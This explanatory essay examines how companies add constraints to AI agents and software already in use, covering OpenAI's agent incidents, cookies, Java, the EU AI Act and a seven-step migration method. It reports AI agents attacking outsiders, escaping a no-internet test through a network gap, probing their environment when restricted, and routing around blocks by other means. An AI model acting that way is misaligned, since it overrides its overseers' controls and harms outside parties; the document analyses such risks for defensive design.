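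OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, based on tests run afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Its researchers had a reason to run the agents without those safeguards, which could have interfered with an evaluation meant to find out what a model can do. But without them, the agents needed much stronger confinement than they had.

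### How researchers worked under the limits

OpenAI has published very little about what its staff thought of the limits or the return to normal work, but it has published figures on computing use. On 7 August, it found that Astra might have critical cyber abilities and required all work on that model to move to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class RL work fell by 59.2%, while the computing allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

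If a is Astra's original share of RL computing, those figures give 0.85 × 0.592a = 0.172(1 − a), so a is about 25% and total RL computing fell by only about 2%. OpenAI also heard from researchers who had found other uses for computing they could no longer use for Astra. This probably made the restriction easier to live with, but it also meant that limiting one model mostly moved activity elsewhere and barely reduced the total. The 2% excludes the disruption after 20 July, when RL computing fell sharply while teams rearranged their work.

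Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). We can't infer from one executive's view how a researcher with a stalled experiment felt.

The first round of limits did not stop an agent from reaching a public chatbot on 20 September. The agent was in a test without internet access and used a gap in the network controls. OpenAI paused training again, and staff member Micah Carroll wrote that "all inference for our most capable models", meaning all running of them, would stay stopped until the company had hardened its systems. The pause Carroll described was broader than the one in July, which had left much of the research running. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed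 on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had barred internet access for all training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The agent in September wasn't supposed to have internet access either, so the ban will work only if OpenAI enforces it better.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the known break-ins came from one cluster of tests in May and June, which used procedures the company had since dropped. In an interview summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), he said OpenAI now monitored all training runs and had moved 5% to 10% of its computing from training to safety. The September escape weakens the claim that the old procedures were the only problem, though it did much less damage than the July attack.

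The restrictions also affected releases. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, without saying for how long, and began releasing the model in early September. Some of the new monitoring also applied to customers, and OpenAI warned that it might interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

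A competitor could benefit from such delays. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that Anthropic had just insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI accepted the restrictions despite that pressure. The accident was only part of the reason. OpenAI's safety policy had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the attack had made them more urgent.

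OpenAI could restrict one agent more easily because it was still in a small trial, and few people are likely to have built their work around it. IT Brief New Zealand describes a long-running agent that OpenAI gave to a limited group of its staff under monitoring. After the agent kept probing its environment when it met restrictions, OpenAI withdrew it, improved its training and monitoring, and restored it with limits.

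### Who was harmed and who was restricted

The three companies spread the costs differently:

| Company | Who suffered the damage | Who had to work under the new limits | Main cost of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A customer | Customers using the agent | Moving database changes by hand |
| Amazon | Shoppers, cloud customers and Amazon | Amazon's engineers | Waiting for reviews and doing them |
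| OpenAI | Hugging Face, other outsiders and OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers, and later some customers | Delayed research, extra computing and interrupted tasks |

All three companies added restrictions within days or weeks, and the accidents probably helped them justify moving that quickly. But they also controlled the systems or employed the people they were restricting, so they needed less consent than Java's maintainers did. These incidents can't establish a general rule, because they were chosen for having led to restrictions. A company that changed nothing after an accident, or quietly dropped its new rule a month later, would be much less likely to be included.

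Replit's restrictions were the easiest to add because they protected the same customers they inconvenienced. Any customer could imagine losing a database as Lemkin had. Amazon's engineers had less to gain from the extra reviews they had to go through, since the outage mostly affected shoppers, though they may still welcome fewer emergencies if the reviews prevent any. At OpenAI, outsiders suffered much of the damage, while the restrictions mostly burdened the company. OpenAI had its own reasons to act, because the agents had also compromised its research systems and public attention made it difficult to carry on as before. A laboratory would have less reason to restrict itself if its agents harmed only outsiders and nobody noticed.

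The wholesaler is in much the same position as Amazon, because its managers worry about the leaked price list while the clerk and the accounts department have to do the extra work.

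## When a constraint has to be built in from the start

The wholesaler could have required approval from the first day, before anyone wrote the accounts script or moved the clerk to another department. But nobody knew then that the dangerous message would be a price list. The eight cases are some guide to when it is worth acting that early. They fill ten rows of the table because cookies and approval prompts each had two outcomes.

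| Case | Dependents | Could the owner see them? | Enforcement point? | Replacement ready? | Who paid | Who gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | None to thousands per library | Partly | No, users choose when to update | Users can keep the old version | Users' developers | Mostly maintainers | 7.9% of programs would break at the next release |
| Java's internal parts | A quarter of packages for Unsafe alone | Mostly | Only from Java 9 | For most parts | Library authors | Java's users and maintainers | Mostly closed after six years |
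| SameSite cookies | Unknown number of sites | Partly | Yes | Yes, a label | Site developers, slightly | Browser users | In force after one retreat |
| Third-party cookies | Publishers and advertisers across the web | Yes, through tests | Yes | Partly | Publishers and advertisers | Browser users, perhaps Google | Abandoned |
| Vista's prompts | Programs that assumed full rights | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most programs | Outside developers and users | Users | Developers repaired many programs |
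| Coding agents' prompts | Most users of the agents | Yes | Yes | Only later | Users | The same users | Users approved nearly everything |
| Retired models | Thousands of applications or more | Accounts, not applications | Yes | Usually a newer model | Developers | Providers | Shutdowns went ahead, most developers moved late |
| Hosted models' refusals and manner | Up to hundreds of millions of people | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Users with harmless requests | Possible victims of misuse | Most limits stayed, some in a narrower form |
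| Google's rules for agents | Unknown | Partly | Partly, it relies on declarations | Incomplete | Developers | Workspace users and Google | Due in February 2027 |
| Limits after accidents | One company's customers or staff | Mostly | Partly | At Replit, yes | Customers, engineers, researchers | Customers and outsiders | In force within weeks |

The number of dependents is a poor predictor of whether a constraint will take effect and stay. Both cookie restrictions affected much of the web, but only one lasted. Knowing more about the dependents didn't guarantee success either. Google measured what publishers would lose without third-party cookies, and the results strengthened the publishers' case for keeping them. AI companies know much less about what their customers have built, yet most of their limits have stayed.

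Having an enforcement point already in place mainly makes a constraint faster to add. Java's maintainers had to build one before they could restrict access to anything, while Anthropic can add a filter overnight. But an enforcement point doesn't guarantee that a constraint will succeed. Chrome was able to enforce both of its cookie rules, and at least one still failed.

The best predictor of whether a constraint can be added later is whether people can continue legitimate work with little difficulty. They could with SameSite labels, Vista's standard rights and Replit's test databases, but publishers could not without third-party cookies. Hosted models are the main exception. Customers who lost fine-tuned models often had no equivalent to move to, but the shutdowns went ahead because those customers couldn't stop them. So it also matters whether the people who lose can delay or evade the change.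 Java's users could stay on an old version, and users of coding agents could keep pressing "yes".

When the people burdened by a constraint also benefit from it, that helps less than one might expect. Replit's customers were in this position and accepted the new limits, but coding agents' users were too, and they approved nearly everything. Ten rows are too few for firm conclusions, and they over-represent changes that drew enough attention for somebody to document them.

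### What waiting costs

In a simple model, the total repair time after adding a constraint is the number of users, times the share who rely on the behaviour it changes, times the hours each of them needs for a repair. Adding the constraint later therefore takes more work if the number of users is growing. The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume that users double every six months.

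| When the constraint arrives | Users | Share relying | Hours per repair | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 5% | 10 | 500 |
| After two years | 16,000 | 5% | 10 | 8,000 |
| After two years, with deeper reliance | 16,000 | 20% | 10 | 32,000 |

A share of 20% is plausible. *Who Broke Me?* cites a study in which changes to default values in Scikit-Learn affected 35% of the programs examined.

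The average of 10 hours could be more misleading, because repairs vary widely. Kim counted the new lines of code in 3,931 projects that moved away from retired models. If each project had needed the median number of lines for its type, the 62 with fine-tuned models would have accounted for about 30% of all the new lines, despite being less than 2% of the projects. A constraint that takes little work on average can therefore take a lot of work for a few people, who have the most reason to fight it.

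Harm also accumulates during the delay. Suppose the unrestricted agent causes one accident a year for every 1,000 users, and each accident takes 500 hours to put right. With the same growth, users would accumulate a combined 10,800 years of use over two years, leading to about 11 accidents that would take about 5,400 hours to put right. Adding the 7,500 extra hours of repairs, waiting would create 12,900 hours of work. With deeper reliance, the total would be 36,900 hours.

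Under this model, a company never gains by waiting to add a constraint while its number of users is growing. But that conclusion depends on the company already knowing which constraint it needs, and on repairs not getting easier. Java's maintainers made repairs easier by spending years developing replacements for Unsafe.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the first half of the dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that interest groups form around a technology and obstruct later controls. The advertising companies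 that depended on third-party cookies fit this description well.

There is a good case for waiting, because an early constraint is a guess, and a wrong guess blocks useful work without preventing harm. A wrong guess is also hard to notice, since nobody finds out what people would have done with an ability they never had. Real use shows which exceptions a rule needs. For example, logins led Google to add a two-minute exception to SameSite. Even after its accidents, Amazon chose a sign-off rule that probably wouldn't have prevented the ones we know about, so a company guessing before any accident is likely to do worse.

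The cost model gives a rough idea of how accurate the early guesses must be. Adding one constraint after two years takes 8,000 hours of repairs. The company could have imposed 16 constraints at the start in the same time, at 500 hours each. If at least one in 16 early guesses is right, guessing early takes no more repair work than waiting. But the wrong constraints also block useful work until somebody removes them, so the guesses would have to be considerably more accurate than that.

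### Building the enforcement point before the rule

A company can avoid part of the dilemma by building the enforcement point early and leaving the rule permissive. The wholesaler could have sent all its assistant's mail through a gateway that let every message pass. After the leak, it could have added a rule there for confidential attachments, and the overnight confirmations would have continued. A narrower rule affects fewer people. Cutting the share of users affected from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the time lost after two years from 8,000 hours to 800.

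This is close to what Collingridge recommended. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often cite the dilemma without engaging with his remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to correct and societies to keep several technical options open, so that they did not depend on any one. For the wholesaler, that could mean keeping a simple program that can send order confirmations without the agent.

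Java's Security Manager is the best evidence against building constraints in early. It was an enforcement point from Java's first version, and it still failed. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) explains why. The designers built it mainly for applets, small programs in web pages, and browsers later stopped running them. The Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses on a 2020 industry list. The maintainers also had to keep hundreds of permission checks working throughout Java and consider the Security Manager whenever they added a feature.

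Java's Security Manager was hard to use. A developer who wanted to limit only which files a program could read had to list every other permission the program needed, or Java would block those operations too. The easiest solution was to grant every permission. The checks also slowed programs down so much that Java left the Security Manager off by default, which gave library authors little reason to make their code work with it.

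Whether an early enforcement point is switched on affects how much a later rule breaks. If every action already passes through a permissive gateway, a new rule breaks only the work that needs what the rule forbids. Turning on a gateway that has been off can break unrelated work as well. OpenJDK now prefers to isolate the whole Java program from outside, which needs far fewer checks. An agent's mail, files and network connections offer similar boundaries, and checking a simple rule there should take little time compared with running the model.

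The reply doesn't answer every objection. People can still come to rely on whatever the permissive rule allows, and a gateway built for the wrong danger is wasted effort. Any gateway also gives power to whoever runs it, as Google's critics point out.

### Deliberate variation

Another approach is to stop people from relying on a behaviour by making it unpredictable from the start. The programming language Go does this with hash tables, which it calls maps. Before version 1, a map's order was unspecified but differed between types of computer, so a test could always pass on one machine and fail on another. Go's release notes for version 1 define the order as unpredictable, even when the same loop runs twice on the same map. The developers expected code that relied on the order to fail early, before it became a problem. They found a few cases of such code in Go itself and fixed them.

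Version 1.1 then accidentally removed the variation for maps with eight or fewer entries, because its new map design left out their random starting point. According to Go's notes for version 1.3, people wrote programs for versions 1.1 and 1.2 that depended on the order of small maps, and restoring the randomness broke them. Most of the failures were in tests. Symonds (2014), in *runtime*, added a test to check that the order stays random, calling this a property "we have consciously pursued".

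When a browser opens a connection using TLS, the standard that encrypts connections between browsers and websites, it lists the options it supports. The server is supposed to ignore any it doesn't recognise, but a faulty server may reject the connection instead. Nobody notices the fault while browsers list only familiar options, so it spreads until a new option is introduced and connections start to fail. GREASE prevents this by reserving meaningless values, some of which browsers include at random. A faulty server then fails immediately, while its developer can still fix it easily.

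Too much randomness can hide the fault. In *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, Benjamin (2020) warns that if the values change with every connection, an automatic retry may succeed and nobody will investigate. He suggests keeping some choices fixed for a period, such as one software release, and tells developers not to retry with GREASE switched off.

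The same idea could suit some agents, though this is speculative. The wholesaler's assistant could have held a random 2% of its messages for approval from the first day. If it sent 40 messages a night, it would have held at least one on 55% of nights (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) and almost certainly within a week. Whoever wrote the accounts script would soon have found that a copy might arrive late, and somebody would have needed time each morning to read drafts. The assistant would have to keep holding a message even if it tried to resend it, because agents retry and look for other ways to finish a task.

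Random holds would work badly where a delay is dangerous or where stopping halfway could damage a database. Customers might also mistake the pauses for faults and choose a competitor's agent. Each hold adds another approval request, and people already tire of these. Random holds seem best suited to making sure programs can handle the reply "waiting for approval", at a low rate and only on messages that can wait until morning.

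### How the law treats systems already in use

Legislators face a similar choice when a new rule would affect systems that people already use. The EU's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or access to essential services. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 111* treats existing systems differently depending on what they are:

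| System already on the market | Treatment |
|---|---|
| High-risk system | Exempt unless its design changes significantly |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose model from before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generator of text, images, audio or video from before 2 August 2026 | Must mark its output by 2 December 2026 |
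| System the Act prohibits | No exemption |

The Act's stated reasons are to give operators time to adapt and to avoid disrupting the market, including for people who already use the systems, according to a passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduced.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Those for stand-alone systems, originally due on 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU had written the rule before it had the means to enforce it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when it confirmed that the standards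 and other tools were available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so companies at least know when to be ready.

The exemption gives companies a reason to sell early. One unit on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. A company that lawfully sells its first recruitment agent on 1 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, while a competitor that starts a day later must comply. The postponement also gives exempt systems 16 more months to spread, which is enough for the number of users to increase about sixfold at the growth rate in the cost model.

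Companies also have a reason to leave an exempt system alone, because a significant change ends the exemption and a major safety improvement could count as one. A company might put off the improvement to avoid the cost of complying with the rest of the rules. This matters less for hosted agents, since their providers change them often and would find it hard to freeze a design for years. The 2030 deadline for public authorities avoids the problem because the exemption ends whether or not the design changes.

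### Which constraints most need early design

The provider of a hosted model can often add refusals on particular subjects later, because it already has a place to apply them. Anthropic tightened its cyber filter within weeks and later loosened its biology filter. Other constraints are much harder to add late.

From the start, agents need identities separate from those of the people and ordinary programs that use the same service. Google didn't require this, and now has to ask developers which of their programs are agents.

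Limits on access to powerful internal functions also need to be set early. Java set none for its Unsafe class, and thousands of packages came to depend on that class. For the same reason, designers of shared standards should make authorisation compulsory from the start. MCP's designers added it later as an option, and most servers in the 2025 survey did not use the standard scheme.

Any agent that runs code should work in an environment separated from live systems. Replit could add this separation fairly easily by starting with new apps. OpenAI had to stop and rearrange research that already depended on looser limits. An agent still got out through a gap two months after the first attack.

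Human approval probably needs early planning too. The evidence for this is weaker, because reviewers tire even when approval prompts have been there from the start. A company should decide early which few actions a person should review, and keep someone available to review them.

Limits on how an AI companion behaves toward its users may be the hardest to add later, because users who lose the old behavior can't restore it themselves. Replika's users could only mourn their old companions, and OpenAI needed two attempts to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

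## How to add a constraint to an agent already in use

A company that didn't build in a constraint can still add one in seven steps. Each step comes from ordinary software, where companies have used it mostly to tighten security. Most of the evidence is those companies' accounts of their own projects, and no public study appears to follow an AI agent through all seven steps.

Much of the guidance in this section comes from two projects. Google used to give computers on its office network direct access to internal servers. Its BeyondCorp programme moved staff to a restricted network, where they reach those servers through gateways that check both the person and the device. Microsoft spent years removing basic authentication from Exchange Online, its hosted mail service. With basic authentication, a program sends a username and password with every request.

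### Step 1: record who relies on the behaviour

The company logs every use of the ability it plans to limit, including which person or job used it and what it affected. Google sampled the traffic through its office routers and found programs that would fail on its new network (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017, *Migrating to BeyondCorp*). *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that some programs with many users but no official support had only "accidentally worked" because the old network gave such broad access.

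A company can immediately remove access that nobody uses. In early 2021 Microsoft began switching off basic authentication for customers with no recorded use of it. Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2021) reports that this soon protected millions of users. The company should also stop new jobs from using an ability it plans to restrict, because existing uses attract more. Google keeps a list of the programs that may still use a system it is removing, and shortens the list as programs stop using the system.

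A log shows only direct users, so it would not include the wholesaler's supplier. A month of records also misses a job that runs once a year. Google shut down its analysis after most staff had moved, and the BeyondCorp team knew less and less about the growing group who still used the old network.

### Step 2: run the rule in report-only mode

In report-only mode, the company checks real activity against the new rule but only logs what the rule would block. Websites can do this with a Content Security Policy, a list of the sources from which a page may load scripts and other content. The browser loads everything as before and reports whatever breaks the policy.

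Google put a simulator on staff computers that compared their traffic with the new network's rules. People whose work already complied could move, and Google used the log to find which services needed repairs before the others could. The simulator could also actually block traffic, so staff could test the restriction and quickly turn it off. Once Google had put its web applications behind the gateway, this process moved more than half of its devices within a year. BeyondCorp's share of support requests fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and Peck and colleagues report 30% fewer support issues than with similar internal changes.

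Report-only mode protects nobody. Google's new computers still joined the old network, and staff could start using more programs that depended on it, so Google eventually made the restricted network the default.

Agents often try something else when a rule blocks them. An agent that can't delete a record may overwrite it instead. A log of the actions the rule would have stopped doesn't show what the agent would have done next, so the company also needs to test the real block on a copy of the system.

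### Step 3: supply a replacement and help people move

The log shows which functions the replacement needs. Someone then has to move each job to the replacement. Google decided in 2012 that the team making the change should usually do this. Under its "Churn Rule", infrastructure teams must move their internal users to new versions themselves or make the change without breaking anything. Google argues that experts can apply what they learn everywhere, which saves each team from learning the problem, using that knowledge once and forgetting it.

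Google drew this conclusion from experience, not from a measured comparison. The rule also depends on Google being able to edit its own code. The provider of a hosted model usually can't edit its customers' programs, though it can give them tools and advice.

A replacement doesn't help people who can't adopt it. Many office printers and scanners send documents through Exchange Online using basic authentication, and only their manufacturers can update them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) reports that customers who ask manufacturers about their plans often get no useful answer. Some have to switch to another mail service.

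A replacement can also be so permissive that it brings back the danger. If the wholesaler gave its assistant an "urgent" command that skipped approval, the assistant might use it for everything.

### Step 4: announce a firm date

Google calls a deprecation "advisory" if it has no deadline and "compulsory" if users' systems will stop working after a set date. At Google, advisory warnings slightly reduced new uses of old systems but rarely got existing users to leave. In a compulsory deprecation, the team in charge needs the power to break the systems of users who have ignored repeated warnings. Longer notice probably helps, as it did with retired models, but only if people believe the deadline will be enforced.

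In September 2021, Microsoft announced that it would start switching off basic authentication in Exchange Online for nearly all uses on 1 October 2022. Customers could temporarily turn it back on, but since the end of 2022 not even Microsoft's support staff have been able to do so, according to the company's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online*.

The exception was SMTP AUTH, which programs and devices use to send mail. Microsoft first planned to end basic authentication for it in September 2025, then postponed this to March and April 2026. Neowin's *Microsoft has an update on Exchange Online Basic Auth removal* quotes Microsoft's promise: "Expect no further delays beyond this date." In January 2026 Microsoft delayed the change again. It now plans to turn basic authentication off by default at the end of December 2026, but administrators will be able to turn it back on.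 Microsoft won't announce a final date until the second half of 2027.

The printers and other old equipment probably explain much of the difference. A company shouldn't call a date firm until it knows the people with the hardest migrations can meet it. Google describes a similar difficulty, in which the last user of an old system runs something the whole organisation needs, and nobody wants to break it to meet a deadline.

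### Step 5: hold short planned outages

In a brownout, a company briefly switches off the old ability, then restores it, so people who missed the notice find out while they can still recover. GitHub scheduled brownouts before it stopped accepting passwords from programs in November 2020. On 30 September and 28 October, passwords would fail from 07:00 to 10:00 and from 16:00 to 19:00 UTC. GitHub wanted the failures to trigger alerts on customers' systems (*Deprecating password authentication*, 2020).

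The two days used the same hours, so a program that ran once a day at 02:00 would have missed all four outages. Outages during working hours are safer because staff are there to respond, but they would not have interrupted the wholesaler's overnight confirmations. GitHub's *Brownout Notice* (2021) announced a 48-hour brownout for another old login method. An outage that long overlaps with every daily job, but with only about two in seven weekly jobs and one in 15 monthly ones. Atlassian's *Deprecation notice* for its code-hosting service Bitbucket announced a series of brownouts over seven weeks in June and July 2026, which gives less frequent jobs a better chance of failing before the change becomes permanent.

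Google often makes each planned outage longer than the last. In 2022, Microsoft scheduled outages of 12 to 48 hours for selected customers and let administrators end them early.

An agent can keep retrying during a brownout until the service returns, so its user notices only a delay and the brownout is less informative. The company should therefore look up which jobs were affected and contact their owners rather than wait for complaints. It also needs to avoid interrupting a job halfway through a change to important data.

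### Step 6: enforce in stages

Google began BeyondCorp with a small group near the project team. It then expanded to offices with trained support staff, and moved critical work only after the rollout had a record of success. A company can also restrict an agent's abilities one at a time, for example by limiting its ability to delete records first and its ability to edit them later.

Microsoft planned to phase out basic authentication for SMTP AUTH differently, by rejecting a small percentage of messages that used it on 1 March 2026 and all of them by 30 April. The January delay cancelled this plan. As with GREASE, automatic retries can hide random failures. If a program tries three times and Exchange Online rejects each attempt independently with a 10% chance, all three attempts fail for one message in 1,000. At 50%, all three fail for one in eight.

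If a safety constraint were phased in this way, a dangerous action would still get through seven times in eight at the halfway stage. Enforcing the whole rule for one group at a time is better. Java's stages had a different weakness, since users who skipped a release missed a stage. A provider that hosts its agent can prevent this.

A staged project can also stop before it is finished. After Google had moved most of its staff, management support weakened and the remaining work didn't get enough money.

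### Step 7: grant exemptions that expire

Some people will need longer than others to adapt. Google let employees exempt themselves from BeyondCorp if their work was on a list of known problems. This kept finance and building security running, but the exemptions lasted much longer than Google expected, and some exempt groups grew to thousands of people.

Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that exemptions should at least expire and require renewal, and that unused ones can end automatically. Google later let people postpone their move until a stated date if they described the work that required the delay and, where possible, named someone who supported it. These requests helped Google find experts who could fix the remaining problems. In 2022, Microsoft let customers keep basic authentication for chosen uses after 1 October, but only until the end of the year.

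An expiry date on an exemption achieves little if renewal is automatic. The person approving the renewal should check whether anyone has worked on a repair since the last approval. Some exemptions, such as verified access for security researchers, may have to be permanent, but someone should still check regularly that the person and the work haven't changed.

### What users of a hosted model can do

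Customers can protect themselves from some changes by choosing a fixed version of a model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a gate that holds back an update until it passes the customer's own tests. The customer writes down what the model must do, groups the tests by type of risk and sets a threshold for each group, so that a better average can't hide a serious failure in one group. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every answer correctly and produce no security violations.

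Chishti and colleagues demonstrated the tests but only proposed the gate. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models, entering them by hand on Anthropic's website. Login and database code stayed fairly stable between models, but structured output often changed. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript for a task that called for Python. A database function from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by Anthropic, but normal variation could also explain the difference.

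They chose their thresholds by intuition, and a strict threshold can cause many false alarms. If a customer runs 20 tests and requires more than 95% to pass, all 20 have to pass. A model that passes each test 98% of the time would fail this requirement about one time in three (1 − 0.98²⁰).

A test gate also can't block a filter that the provider adds to every version overnight, though repeated tests could reveal it. When the gate can block an update, it may keep out a useful safety constraint, because a new refusal looks like a failed test. Somebody should review the failed tests before rejecting the new version.

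### Whether AI makes repairs cheaper

If AI could reliably repair broken programs, adding a constraint late would be much easier. In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen and colleagues tested AI repair on 100 behavioural breaks caused by library updates, 41 in Python projects and 59 in JavaScript. Two low-priced open models attempted every repair three times, with limits of 100 steps, 30 minutes and $4 per attempt.

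Working alone, the models succeeded in about 50% to 60% of attempts. In about two thirds of the failures, the agent never identified which library command had changed. The researchers then ran the failing test with both versions of the library and recorded where the results first differed. They gave the agent this difference and the relevant parts of the library's changes. The full changes had a median length of 115,866 lines.

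| Model | Success working alone | Success with the added evidence | Cases repaired in all three attempts, with evidence | Cost per successful repair, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-coder | 49.7% | 58.0% | 42 of 100 | 9.6 cents |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.0% | 67.3% | 56 of 100 | 5.4 cents |

Running the models costs very little, so most of the remaining expense is people's time. Suppose a change breaks 1,000 programs and each takes a person ten hours to repair, for a total of 10,000 hours. If AI repairs 58% of them and a person spends half an hour checking each of those repairs, the total falls to about 4,500 hours. Stronger models would probably repair more, but the study didn't test any. Its success rates may be too high, because a repair can pass the tests and still be wrong.

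The larger objection is that an agent making repairs may restore the forbidden behaviour in another way. Some of the repairs accepted in the study restore the old behaviour, for instance by explicitly setting a default that the library had changed. This is fine after an ordinary update, but it defeats a safety constraint. If the wholesaler asked an agent to get the overnight confirmations working again, the agent might send them through another mail account that needs no approval.

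The study prevented two similar shortcuts by discarding the agent's changes to the tests and rejecting any repair that went back to the old library. For a safety constraint, the agent making the repair should have neither the forbidden permission nor the power to grant it. The tests should also attempt the forbidden action and pass only if the attempt fails. A person still needs to review the repair, because tests cover only the routes somebody thought of.

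### A worked example: an agent that can change a live database

In this invented example, an online shop's agent has the right to change the live database at any time without asking. The shop removes this right over six months. A "job" is any regular task that uses the right.

| Month | Step | What the shop finds | What it decides | Jobs left to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record | 62 jobs make 12,000 changes, and 9 jobs have no known owner | No new job may use the right | 62 |
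| 2 | Report-only | The draft rule would stop 10,400 changes by 50 jobs | Build four commands that cover 9,100 of those changes | 50 |
| 3 | Replacement | The commands work for 30 jobs | The project team moves them | 20 |
| 4 | Firm date | Owners of 8 more jobs ask for help, and 3 other jobs need bulk changes | The team moves the 8, and the right will end in month 6 | 12 |
| 5 | Brownouts | Owners of 5 unclaimed jobs come forward | The team moves those jobs | 7 |
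| 6 | Stages and exemptions | Of the last 4 unclaimed jobs, one turns out to matter | The team moves it, drops the other 3 and exempts the bulk jobs | 3 |

In the first month, the shop checks the log, finds that no job has ever deleted a whole table, and immediately removes that ability. The draft rule in month 2 still lets the agent edit two tables that hold only unfinished drafts. Twelve jobs use only those tables, so they need no repair.

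Each new command checks the order number and then does one routine thing, such as marking the order as shipped. The agent can use these commands at any time, but it can't combine them to rewrite the price of every product.

The shop runs two planned outages, one for two hours and one for 24 hours. Neither falls on the first of the month, so both miss a stock valuation that runs only on that day. When the shop switches off the unclaimed jobs at the start of month 6, the valuation fails and its owner calls that morning. If the shop had switched off everything at once, the team would have had to sort through more failures before finding this one.

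The three bulk jobs lose the standing right too. For the next 60 days, a named person can give the agent access for one hour at a time, after reviewing the planned changes. Meanwhile, the team builds a safer bulk command. If it isn't ready by the end of the 60 days, the owner has to ask for an extension and explain the delay.

### When to restrict first

The six-month plan makes sense only if the agent is unlikely to do serious damage in the meantime. If the shop had removed the right on the first day, its staff would have had to make about 10,400 changes a month by hand. At a minute each, that is 173 hours a month, or 520 hours over the three months it took to supply the replacement and move most jobs. If repairing a badly corrupted database would take 5,000 hours, removing the right immediately saves time on average when the chance of such damage in those three months exceeds about 10%.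 The shop should remove it immediately at a much lower chance if the damage would hurt customers or be irreversible.

Gradual migration is the wrong choice if an agent is already causing serious harm or attackers are exploiting the weakness. In September 2021 Microsoft wrote that "Customers are compromised through Basic Auth every day", yet it gave customers who still used Basic Auth another year. The delay may have been reasonable, because cutting everyone off at once would have stopped many people's email, but it left customers exposed. By contrast, after its agents' attack in July 2026, OpenAI restricted them first.

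A company that restricts first should block the smallest set of actions that removes the danger, and assign people to do the urgent work by hand. It doesn't need report-only mode or brownouts for those actions, because the block itself shows who depends on them. The company can then build a replacement and restore the safe uses. It should also set a date to review the emergency block, because staff may find ways around it if nobody is working to improve it.

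Stopping an agent can be dangerous too, for example if a hospital relies on it to reorder medicines. In that case, people have to be ready to take over before anyone switches it off. The wholesaler's problem is simpler. If the wholesaler had blocked all attachments on the afternoon of the leak, invoices would have waited a few days for a clerk, but no more price lists could have gone out as attachments.
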